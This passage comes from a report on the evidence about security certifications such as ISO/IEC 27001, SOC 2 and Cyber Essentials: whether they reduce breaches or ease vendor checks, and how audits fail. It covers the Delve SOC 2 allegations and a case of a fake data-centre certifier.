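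PECB adds that the breached companies either had not implemented the standard or had not implemented it properly. An adviser can always blame a breach on improper implementation, so by this reasoning no breach could count against the standard.

Independent research on ISO/IEC 27001 is scarce. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard, which found that certification had mixed effects on the technical security of companies that run Norway's electricity grid. That study measured how well protected the companies were but did not count breaches. Other researchers have studied how share prices respond to certification, but this cannot replace data on incidents.

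PCI DSS is the standard that card companies impose on businesses that handle card payments. The best-known evidence about it comes from Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells assessments against the standard. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* stated that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is stronger evidence than a list of missing certificates, because the investigators examined what each company did. However, they investigated after a breach, when they knew there was probably a failing to find. The same report found that four in five companies failed an interim compliance check, so failings were also common among companies with no reported breach.

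Verizon's finding doesn't show how often companies with a valid certificate suffer breaches, which would be more useful to a buyer. The American retailer Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had stolen about 40 million of its customers' card numbers.

HITRUST, an American organisation that began in health care, publishes an annual breach rate for its own certificate holders, which most schemes don't do. Its 2025 *Trust Report* gives the share of certified environments with a reported breach in 2024 as 0.59%. An "environment" is the set of systems that the certificate covers, so a breach elsewhere in the company doesn't count. HITRUST sells the certificates, and the rate has no matched comparison group. It also can't be compared with figures such as the 43% of British businesses that reported a breach or attack in the past year in a government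 survey, because that survey covers whole businesses and counts attacks as well as successful breaches.

No one seems to have published a comparison of breach rates for companies with and without a SOC 2 report, and making one would be difficult. There is no public register of SOC 2 reports, and companies usually show them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. Each company also describes its own system and commitments, so two reports may cover quite different controls. Where nearly every established software vendor has a report, the vendors without one are mostly young and small, which makes them a poor comparison group.

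### Controls without certificates in Israel

Certification can reduce incidents only if the security controls behind it work. The best evidence that they do comes from a study by Gandal and colleagues, which did not examine certification itself. It used an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 2,020 of 2,500 firms replied. The survey asked which of 20 security controls each firm used and whether it had dealt with a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

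In a simple comparison, each extra control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet. This is probably because firms buy protection after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets. The same problem affects any comparison of certified and uncertified firms, and here it was strong enough to reverse the result, making the controls look harmful.

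Gandal and colleagues deal with this by using an instrumental variable, something that leads some firms to adopt more controls but is otherwise unrelated to whether they suffer incidents. If the firms it affects also have fewer incidents, the extra controls must be the reason. Their instrument is whether a firm said it had fully implemented guidance that the Israeli government issued in June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. They could use it only for the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, of which 384 said they had fully implemented it.

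The averages show roughly how the method works:

| | Fully implemented the guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of controls** | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| **Firms with an incident** | 42% | 49% |

The first group had 1.1 more controls on average and an incident rate 7 percentage points lower. If the controls account for the whole difference, each one reduces the chance of an incident by about 6 points (7 / 1.1). After adjusting for differences between the firms, Gandal and colleagues estimate a reduction of 4.7 points per control.

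They also estimate the effect of using six basic controls together: strong passwords, two-factor authentication, prompt updates, software its maker still supports, malware protection, and encryption. Most of these overlap with Cyber Essentials. For the firms most at risk, which are large, use cloud services and sell online, having all six reduces the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

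The size of that reduction is very uncertain. The p-value is 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. An "incident" in the survey also includes attempts that a security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

The bigger worry is the study's instrument, which is whether a firm followed the guidance. Gandal and colleagues treat this as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to adopt more controls. But a vigilant firm may also use the same controls better, for example by reading its software's warnings. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. The researchers think the firms that had not implemented it adopted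 their controls later, perhaps after an attack. The same gap would appear if vigilance helped in other ways, and the method would then overstate the effect of the controls.

The estimate may also be too small, Gandal and colleagues argue, because some firms may have implemented the guidance because they had been attacked. On balance, the study makes it likely that basic controls reduce incidents, but it does not reliably show by how much.

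### Specific controls compared with management systems

No published study seems to compare breach rates under a list of specific controls, such as Cyber Essentials, with those under a management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001. The indirect evidence favours specific controls. Researchers can explain clearly how installing updates promptly stops an attack, and the Israeli results suggest that firms with such controls suffer fewer incidents. There is no comparable explanation or evidence for writing a risk assessment or holding a management review.

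Firms with a certified management system may still lack some basic controls, although in theory the system should lead them to adopt these anyway. In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five technical controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Some of these organisations may have judged a control unnecessary, or their certificate may cover only part of the business. Still, a buyer who assumes that ISO/IEC 27001 includes the basic controls could easily be wrong.

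The weakness of specific lists is that attackers can read them. Cyber Essentials is not designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks, and a firm with a working management system may spot a danger that no list includes. About a quarter of Cyber Essentials users hold both certificates. An insurer could test what each certificate adds by following firms that hold one and then get the other, and comparing their claims with those of similar firms that don't get the second.

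The case for requiring specific controls also supports testing them. Assessors for the basic tier of Cyber Essentials review a firm's own account of its security, while assessors for Plus test its devices and can find, for example, a laptop without updates. If insurers published claim rates separately for the two tiers, buyers would get a first indication of whether the extra testing is associated with fewer claims, though a lower rate for Plus could partly reflect that more careful firms probably choose it.

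A specific control for the finance director's agent might block payments to a new bank account until a person approves them. A tester could check this in an afternoon by trying to get a payment through. Choosing which controls to require is harder. The British analysts picked their five after studying how attackers got in, and an AI scheme would need a similar record of attacks on agents to choose its controls with the same confidence.

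## Evidence that certificates make buying and selling easier

The effect of certificates on transaction costs is easier to study than their effect on safety, because most firms know why they applied for a certificate and how long they spend answering customers' questions, but few can tell whether a certificate prevented a break-in. The most detailed figures are in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the full report of DSIT's survey of certificate holders.

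### What certificate holders say about purchasing

The survey asked holders for the main reason they first got certified. The most common answer, at 35%, was a contractual requirement, which the report attributes mainly to government contracts. British central government requires the certificate for some contracts, such as those where the supplier handles personal information. Another 19% wanted to reassure customers about their security, and 17% said a customer had required it. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their own security. On average, a third of the contracts that holders had signed in the past 12 months required the certificate.

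Among certificate holders, 60% spend some time checking their own suppliers' security. Of these, 48% save time when a supplier has the basic certificate and 59% when it has Cyber Essentials Plus, the tier that includes testing. Checking an uncertified supplier takes them 264 minutes on average. The basic certificate reduces this by 58 minutes (22%) and Plus by 84 (32%), so buyers still do most of the checking themselves.

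Among respondents answering as suppliers, 76% said the certificate reduces the burden of proving their security to customers, though this includes 17% who said it does so only to a limited extent. Someone at a large non-governmental organisation said the certificate could replace a questionnaire that takes up to four hours. But a large company said no customer's questionnaire had ever let it skip the remaining questions because it was certified. Some overseas customers hadn't heard of the scheme and asked for ISO/IEC 27001 instead.

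A survey like this is good evidence of why people applied for a certificate, since they usually know their reasons, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved. The respondents gave rough estimates that Pye Tait Consulting could not verify, and people who have paid for a certificate may want to believe it was worth the money. Certificate holders also aren't typical buyers, since 61% of them are more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with only 23% of organisations that never held the certificate. Certificates also can't save checking time for buyers that never check their suppliers, and only 13% of British businesses formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to another government survey from 2023.

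German firms gave security more weight than British firms did. *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 125 German companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, which rated their motives on a five-point scale. Preventing incidents ranked first, averaging 4.09, followed by customer demand at 3.94. British companies had to pick a single motive, which may explain part of the difference. Among German information-technology companies, which AI vendors resemble most, customer demand ranked first (4.37, against 3.29 in other industries). These companies were also more likely than those in other industries to report that the certificate had increased their sales.

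### How an event study works

Share prices offer a way to measure the value of a certificate without relying on its holders' opinions. In an event study, researchers check whether a company's shares rose or fell more than usual around the day of some news. They first use about a year of earlier prices to estimate how the shares normally move with the market. Then they calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

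where β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market and α is their usual drift apart from it.

Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, give the example of Capita, a British outsourcing company. One of its subsidiaries renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. The market rose 0.20% that day. Capita's shares usually moved about half as much as the market and had been drifting down slightly, so they were expected to rise 0.04%. They rose 0.79%, and the difference of 0.75% is called the abnormal return.

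One company's shares could have risen that day for reasons unrelated to the certificate, so researchers average over many companies and leave out those with other big news at the time. The method assumes that investors notice the certificate and quickly work out what it is worth. That is doubtful for a subsidiary's routine renewal, and more than half of the 145 Cyber Essentials certificates in the study belonged to subsidiaries.

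Across those 145 certificates, share prices rose by an average of 1.06% more than expected over six days. But the gain fell to 0.30% when Malliouris and Simpson limited the influence of extreme values, and returns were higher than expected in only 55% of cases, which is not clearly more than chance would produce.

### Conflicting results for ISO/IEC 27001

The first event studies of ISO/IEC 27001 found no benefit. *Reducing cyber harassment through de jure standards* (Tejay and Shoraka, 2011) concluded that the standard created no financial value for certified organisations. Mirtsch and colleagues report that this study covered 32 American companies, and that Hsu and colleagues (2016) found no gain in share prices or financial results at 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, a thesis at National Taiwan University,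 also found no gain. One possible reason given in the thesis is that most certificates cover only part of the organisation, so investors may see them as a half-hearted commitment.

A larger study found a benefit. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 announcements by companies listed in the United States. Share prices rose 0.72% more than expected over the day before the announcement and the day itself. The earlier studies could easily have missed an effect of this size. If returns varied as much in their samples as in this one, a study of 32 firms would detect it only about one time in four.

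The gain seems too large to be the value of the certificate alone. The median company in the sample was worth $6.9 billion, so a 0.72% gain is about $49 million, roughly 500 times the average certification cost of $100,000 that Deane and colleagues cite. Large companies pay more than that average, but probably not hundreds of times more. Investors may have taken the news as a sign of good management in general. Companies also choose which certificates to announce and when, and may prefer to announce them when business is going well.

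Malliouris and Simpson used a register of certificates instead of press releases and found the opposite. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 1.17% over the six days around 76 certifications in various countries. They suggest that investors expected the standard to cost more than it would save. But nearly half of these certifications took place in 2018, so the same market events may have affected some of the companies' share prices. It's also unclear how many investors knew about the certificates.

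Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023), includes a study he and colleagues first published in 2022. It compared 143 certified US-listed companies with uncertified ones of similar industry, size and past performance. From two years before certification to two years after, the median certified company's return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) improved by 1.55 percentage points more than that of its matches. Operating profit per employee improved by about $8,300 more.

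Sales, by contrast, grew faster than at the matched companies in the year before certification, with no significant further gain afterwards. Customers may have signed contracts while the company was still preparing for its audit. But it's at least as likely that companies already growing applied for certificates, and Levine and Toffel's results for ISO 9001 raise the same doubt. The profit figures raise a similar doubt, because 1.55 points is about $15 million a year for a company with $1 billion of assets, which is a lot to attribute to a certificate.

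| Study of ISO/IEC 27001 | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka | 32 American companies | No significant change in share price | Too small |
| Hsu and colleagues | 25 companies in Europe and the United States | No significant gain in share price or finances | Too small |
| Deane and colleagues | 111 announcements in the United States | Shares up 0.72% over two days | Companies choose what to announce |
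| Malliouris and Simpson | 76 certifications in various countries | Shares down 1.17% over six days | Nearly half in one year |
| Podrecca | 143 companies listed in the United States | Higher profitability and productivity | Better-run companies may be keener to certify |

The clearest evidence that a certificate can win business by informing buyers comes from research on ISO 9000, a quality management standard. *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) tracked American factories for 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, as one would expect if buyers used the certificate as a signal.

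### Three ways a certificate can pay

A certificate can benefit its holder by sparing customers duplicate checks, opening contracts closed to uncertified vendors, or winning the holder undeserved trust. All three raise the holder's profits, so studies of share prices and accounts can't distinguish between them, though the difference matters to everyone else.

Avoided checks save work for both sides, and the British survey suggests that this saving is real but modest.

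Access to contracts probably matters more to many holders. Netflix, for example, asks its post-production partners for ISO/IEC 27001 certification, according to Podrecca. Malliouris and Simpson think government contracts may explain why investors welcomed Cyber Essentials, since staffing and defence companies held many of the certificates in their sample. At G4S, a security company that depended heavily on government work, shares rose by an average of 2.1% more than expected over the four days around each certification.

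Much of this gain comes at the expense of other vendors. If a $1 million contract goes to a certified vendor instead of an uncertified one, total sales don't change. The customer benefits only if the certified vendor is better or cheaper, and may pay more if requiring certification leaves fewer bidders. Researchers could test for this by checking whether rivals' share prices fall when a company gets certified. If they do, the certificate is probably moving business from one company to another.

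*International standards and international trade* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2014) found that ISO 9000 certificates increased trade between countries, but that countries with many certificates gained most. For countries with few, the cost of complying made the standard a trade barrier. *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation* (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2026) studied how ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, spread in 128 countries between 2006 and 2017. Its results suggest that firms use certification as a signal especially where regulation is less strict. Foreign customers who can't rely on a country's laws may rely on the certificate instead. However, the study explains the number of certificates, not whether they led to more trade.

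Misplaced trust is the hardest of the three to measure. In the British survey, 73% of certificate holders had more confidence in certified suppliers, but most couldn't tell whether incidents had fallen, so the survey can't show whether that confidence is justified.

An online experiment with 202 people, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses*, found that a certificate from an independent body softened investors' reactions to a data breach. This could be a mistake, because a breach is evidence that the controls failed, or it could be sensible, if the certificate makes bad luck a more likely explanation than carelessness. Real investors may not make this allowance. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (Shoraka, 2011) found that share prices reacted to breaches in the same way whether or not the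 company was certified.

### One audit against a hundred questionnaires

Suppose a vendor of invoice-paying agents has 100 customers. Each customer spends 4.4 hours checking the vendor, the British average for an uncertified supplier, and the vendor spends 4 hours answering each one. In total, they spend 840 hours, which costs $84,000 at $100 an hour. If a single $30,000 audit covered the same questions equally well, the vendor and its customers would save $54,000. This is a gain for society as a whole, because staff can spend the time on something useful and nobody else has lost a sale.

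The gain depends on customers dropping their questions, because this audit has to remove 36% of the work on both sides to break even. British buyers report a 22% reduction for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate and 32% for Cyber Essentials Plus. A 22% reduction here would save about $18,500, which is less than the audit costs, and a 32% reduction would also fall short.

False reassurance can cancel the gain even if every customer drops its questionnaire. Let N be the number of customers, h the cost of each check avoided and A the cost of the audit. Let d be the increase in each customer's chance of a loss because it relied on the certificate, and L the size of that loss. Then

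net gain = Nh − A − NdL

Here Nh is $84,000 and A is $30,000, so the gain disappears when dL reaches $540 per customer. If a successful fraud costs $50,000, that happens when the chance of fraud rises by 1.08 percentage points. If it rises by 3 points, the customers lose $150,000 to extra fraud, and the vendor and customers together are $96,000 worse off than with the questionnaires.

The size of d depends partly on how useful the questionnaires were. If they never revealed a problem, d may be zero, and replacing them with an equally uninformative certificate saves money, though the customers could have saved the whole $84,000 by dropping the questionnaires and not asking for a certificate. The risk increases if the finance director trusts the certificate too much, for example by raising the amount her agent can pay without approval, or by not noticing that it doesn't cover the product she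 is buying.

This calculation leaves out a benefit of duplicate checks, which is that one customer may catch a flaw the others miss. Suppose each customer has an independent 2% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and the vendor fixes it for everyone once it knows. The chance that at least one of 100 customers finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and many audits would be less likely to find it. In practice the chance is probably much lower, because customers ask similar questions and the vendor sends them the same answers. An audit can include work that no single customer would pay for. For $30,000, a specialist could spend weeks attacking the agent, while a customer with 4.4 hours can do little more than read what the vendor wrote.

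### Demand for AI certificates

Buyers have published little data on how often they require AI certificates or how much time the certificates save. The American bank trade groups that asked regulators to support certification represent buyers, and their request shows that banks want an easier way to check vendors, but not that banks would shorten their checks for certified vendors. Other statements, such as BlackLine's announcement and NSAI's sales page, come from organisations with something to sell, so they are evidence that sellers expect demand, which is weaker than evidence that customers have changed how they buy.

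The finance director's company could collect better data from its own purchases. For each AI vendor, it could record which certificates the vendor held, how many hours staff spent checking it and how long the contract took to sign. It could then send a short questionnaire to a randomly chosen half of the certified vendors and the full one to the rest. The company could compare the hours spent on each group to see how much staff time the short questionnaire saves, and judge the risk of relying on the certificate by the serious problems that only the full questionnaire uncovered.

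## How applicants and auditors behave: records and case reports

The finance director can safely send certified vendors a shorter questionnaire only if they are at least as trustworthy as uncertified vendors. In the early years of the web, an American company called TRUSTe gave a well-known privacy seal to websites that met its rules on handling personal information. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

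### Who applied for a privacy seal

Edelman checked a large internet provider's list of more than 500,000 leading websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Only a small fraction of sites had the seal, so these figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have it as a trustworthy one.

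This is adverse selection. A seal may help a doubtful shop a lot but adds little for a famous one that customers already trust. In the signalling model, a certificate is worth the same to safe and unsafe firms. But if it is worth more to unsafe firms and the certifier checks little, unsafe firms will be keener to apply.

The gap could also arise because simple sites, which only display information, rarely apply for privacy seals and have few ways to harm a visitor. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* using only "complex" commercial sites, and the gap remained large and statistically significant. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but that could explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor judged TRUSTe's clients more harshly than other sites.

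TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. It wrote that 12% of applicants on average did not earn the seal, and that every site that did had to change something first. But these figures don't rule out adverse selection, because the more untrustworthy sites TRUSTe screened out, the worse its applicants must have been. If every applicant it rejected was untrustworthy, about 17% of all its applicants were (12% plus 5.4% of the remaining 88%), nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. The required changes may well have improved some sites, but not enough to make sites with the seal as trustworthy as those without it.

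TRUSTe could have made a better argument about scope, because its standard concerned informed choice over personal data. A site could conceivably have met that standard by stating openly that it would pass on visitors' email addresses, and then earned a bad rating for the spam that followed. Anyone who took the seal as a sign of a safe site would have been misled, even though it was accurate about the privacy policy.

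A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman judged that it had limited positive value as a guide to trustworthy sites. The contrast suggests that stricter entry rules can keep out the worst applicants, but two seals are too few to prove it, since they may also have attracted different kinds of business.

### Garages that lose the drivers they fail

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, much as AI vendors choose their certifier. Drivers have a reason to prefer lenient garages because they must pay for repairs if their car fails. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages and similar businesses to study whether competition makes garages more lenient.

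Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* interprets this as pressure to be illegally lenient, and argues that the pressure is strongest where rules limit competition on price. Garages there can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

The records contain test results but not the cars' actual emissions, so they can't prove that any particular pass was false. Pass rates may be higher in areas with many garages because drivers there own newer cars. Losing customers whose cars fail isn't proof of cheating either, because even an honest garage would lose more of them when it has competitors nearby. But it does show that garages have a stronger financial reason to pass cars that should fail where competition is stronger, and the higher pass rates are what one would expect if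 garages act on it.

Certifiers of AI vendors can compete on price, so they may face less pressure to be lenient. But a vendor that fails an audit loses far more than the price of an exhaust repair. If customers treat all accredited certificates alike, more certifiers could lower both prices and standards. An accreditation body could check for this by comparing failure rates in countries with few certifiers and countries with many, or by tracking each certifier's failure rate as rivals enter its market.

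### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing and electronics brands often have auditors check their suppliers' factories for problems such as unsafe conditions and underpaid workers. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 of these audits to learn which auditors report more violations.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same individual had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

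The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment but is weaker evidence because nobody assigned the payer at random. A factory that pays for its own audit may have prepared better for it. A returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed the earlier ones. The effect of training is harder to attribute to differences between factories, because trained teams would have to visit worse ones. That could happen if audit companies send their best people to the most difficult sites.

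If training matters, an honest certifier can miss a great deal. Someone who has spent ten years reading access policies may not recognise a weak defence against instructions hidden in an invoice. The finance director could ask the vendor who did the audit, what they have tested before, and how many times they have audited this vendor. A certifier that changes its auditors every cycle would avoid some of the familiarity problem without giving up the client.

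### How Delve promised compliance in days

Large sets of records can show where auditors are lenient, but not how a worthless report reaches the buyer without anyone objecting. Individual cases are better evidence of that, but they don't show how often it happens, because a case usually becomes public only when someone leaks documents, sues or prosecutes. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says that most companies hire credible firms for their SOC reports, but she gives no figures. To estimate the share of reports that contain fabrication, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample. If a sample of 300 contained none, the true share would probably be below 1%.

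The best-known recent case is Delve, a start-up that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023. It sold software that was supposed to use AI to get companies through SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other frameworks in days instead of months. Delve collected each client's evidence on its platform, and outside audit firms signed the reports. Y Combinator, an investor that also coaches start-ups, accepted Delve into its programme in 2024, and Delve raised $32 million a year later.

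The main accusations come from an anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, who writes as DeepDelver and worked with people at other clients. DeepDelver (2026) reports in *Delve* that the first offer for SOC 2 was $15,000. After the client mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) included. If that account is right, the offer should have worried any buyer, because $6,000 would have paid for the test at only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits.

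### The leak and the allegations

In December 2025, someone emailed a few hundred Delve clients, saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. According to DeepDelver, Delve denied everything when clients asked. DeepDelver published the accusations in March 2026, with links to the leaked files.

The allegations fall into two groups, the first of which concerns what a client could see on the platform. DeepDelver alleges that the platform let clients accept, with a click, ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, records of three invented security incidents, and a list of ten risks that was the same for every client. A public "trust page" allegedly listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver used the platform, so this is first-hand testimony, though from someone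 with a grievance.

The other group of allegations concerns the auditors. DeepDelver alleges that Delve itself wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms, mostly Indian ones operating through American shell companies, signed without checking. A client couldn't have seen this happen, and DeepDelver infers it largely from the leaked files.

News reports most often repeated the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The newsletter Analytics Drift describes the 493 reports as allegedly "99.8% identical". But 493 divided by 494 is also 99.8%, so that percentage may be the share of reports that used the same text, not a measure of how similar any two were. This matters because honest SOC 2 reports also share a good deal of wording. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. If some of the leaked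 files were unfinished drafts, that would explain more of the overlap.

Templates can't explain everything DeepDelver alleges. Two companies may reasonably share a paragraph on what a firewall is for, but they are unlikely to have the same risks, and an auditor who tested both should have recorded different samples and sometimes different results. DeepDelver also recalls Delve's staff saying that no client had ever failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged an issue with its process. If an honest auditor had even a 1% chance of objecting in each audit, the chance of no objection in 500 audits would be less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A perfect record is therefore suspicious, though Delve allegedly used it as a selling point.

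DeepDelver also admits that the author's company adopted Delve's ready-made policies knowing they were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. This deliberate decoupling misled the company's own customers, who had no access to the platform.

### Denial, apology and the break with Y Combinator

In a video on 3 April 2026, the founders denied the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that they blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and that Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve said its own investigation had found evidence that the attacker had posed as a customer, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance (2026). Even if the attacker did so, the leaked reports could still be genuine.

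Kocalar confirmed at about the same time that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways". *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a post by Captain Compliance, another company in the compliance business, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly wrote that he had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The message is about trust between founders and isn't a finding about the audits. It could refer to a separate accusation that Delve had sold another Y Combinator start-up's open-source software as its own work. Delve replied that the licence allowed it to use the code and that it had rebuilt much of the code.

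Delve removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network and offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to a summary of press coverage by Observatorio Global UDLAP (2026). Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve thus accepted that some of its clients' audits were not good enough, but not that anyone had fabricated them. By then several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced that they were moving to competitors.

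No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026. On 1 April, a plaintiff filed a related class action in California against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, over a security breach. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) describes Mercor as having relied on Delve. Even if it did, a breach at one client doesn't prove that the client's audit was worthless, or that a better one would have prevented the breach.

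### Why nobody compared the reports

The accountant who signs a SOC 2 report is supposed to be the first check. If DeepDelver is right, that check failed because the audit firms depended on Delve for work. Suppose an accounting firm gets 300 audits a year through one software company, at $2,000 each. If it fails one client's audit, it could lose all $600,000. A client that chooses its own auditor can threaten only its own fee.

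Taking the choice of auditor away from the client helps only if whoever makes the choice instead wants accurate results. In Gujarat, a central pool paid the auditors. Delve also reportedly acted as an intermediary between clients and their auditors, selling the audit as part of a package, but its business depended on clean reports.

The accounting profession checks auditors through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), enrolled firms must have a review every three years. A firm that passed in early 2024 could have signed hundreds of reports for clients of a new start-up before its next review. The reviewer might then have opened only one SOC 2 file, and a copied report looks much like an honest one until someone compares it with another report.

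Customers also had difficulty comparing reports, because SOC 2 reports are usually confidential and each buyer saw its own vendor's report and few others. The leak let outsiders make the comparison, though some auditors had apparently made it already. In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, an auditor at an established firm said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that any five reports from certain high-volume providers were the same except for the client's logo. The auditor named no company and works for a firm that competes with cheap audits, but the complaint was specific enough to investigate.

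### What the accountants' body and accreditors did next

The AICPA responded mainly by telling peer reviewers to compare reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short audits, may now pick several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm and check them for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these show that the firm didn't follow professional standards, the reviewer will probably mark the work "nonconforming", which can oblige the firm to change its quality controls or have outsiders recheck finished reports. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the lead reviewers of firms that issue SOC 2 reports.

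A reviewer can catch a firm that copies most of its reports by comparing five chosen at random. The chance that at least two of the five come from the same template is 99% if the firm uses that template for 80% of its reports, but only 26% if it uses it for 20%. A firm that copied only for its smallest clients could escape detection unless the reviewer deliberately chose the cheapest and fastest audits.

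Peer review also doesn't cover people who never enrolled. Pawlicki says accountants who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling, and unlicensed people who pose as accountants, are breaking state law. State boards of accountancy would have to act against them. If the allegation about shell companies is true, part of the problem was signers outside peer review, and a customer could have found this out by looking up the signing firm's licence and its latest peer review.

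The AICPA has addressed the commercial pressure as well. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants that they may lose their independence if a software company sets the audit fee, imposes deadlines or sends them most of their clients. Accountants also may not let a partner promise a "100% pass rate" on their behalf. This guidance applies the existing ethics code, so it should make violations easier to recognise, but an accountant who knowingly signs a blank report has already ignored the code. The AICPA is also considering a quality badge for firms that do SOC work, and buyers would have to ask the same questions about the badge as about the SOC reports.

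ISO/IEC 27001 certificates come under accreditors instead, and no accreditor seems to have announced action over Delve. Accreditors' public records contain little about poor auditing in general. ANAB, an American accreditor, lists seven suspensions of management-system certifiers that began between October 2022 and October 2025. It gives the reason as "voluntary" for six and "financial" for the other. A certifier may volunteer for suspension because it expects a harsher sanction, so the list doesn't prove that ANAB ignores bad audits. But it doesn't show buyers which certifiers do poor work.

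### The certifier that allegedly did not exist

In October 2024, American prosecutors charged the chief executive of a data-centre company with inventing a certifier. The customer was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and paid the company about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, the executive created an entity called Uptime Council and drafted letters in its name stating that the company's data centre in Maryland had reached Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security. Data Center Dynamics' *IT firm boss charged with fraud over false data center Tier IV* points out that a genuine certifier of data centres has a very similar name, the Uptime Institute. A busy purchasing officer could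 easily have confused the two.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary by the SEC's internal investigators (SEC OIG), reports that prosecutors deferred the case under an agreement filed on 21 January 2026. The executive must pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service. In August, the executive and the company, AiNET, agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a civil case. Peoples Gazette (2026) reports that the SEC's contract required at least Tier III, and that the government alleged the data centre fell short of even that. According to GRC Report, the government also alleged that Uptime Council was not an operating company and never inspected the building. The settlement resolves these allegations but doesn't establish that they are true.

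The payments come to at most $3.3 million, less than a third of what the SEC had paid. In the model of sham certificates, a vendor that is caught loses its contracts. In this case the contract had ended six years before the charges, so only the penalty remained as a deterrent. A buyer can strengthen the deterrent with a contract clause that entitles it to a refund if the certificate is false.

The SEC also had other evidence, because during the contract it had trouble with the data centre's security, cooling and power, all of which the supposed certificate covered. Repeated power problems at a site supposedly given the highest rating for reliability would have been a good reason to call the certifier. According to the internal investigators, the executive still had an employee send the SEC an updated letter about five years after the first.

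The finance director should look for the certifier named on the vendor's certificate in an accreditor's list of approved certifiers, then use the contact details there to ask the certifier whether it issued the document. Searching for warnings about the certifier is a poor substitute. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation*, for example, lists organisations that misuse the accreditor's name, including one in Saudi Arabia that kept using IAS's mark in 2026 after a suspension, but it would not include an invented certifier that claims no accreditation.

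## AI certification schemes in use and what is known of their effects

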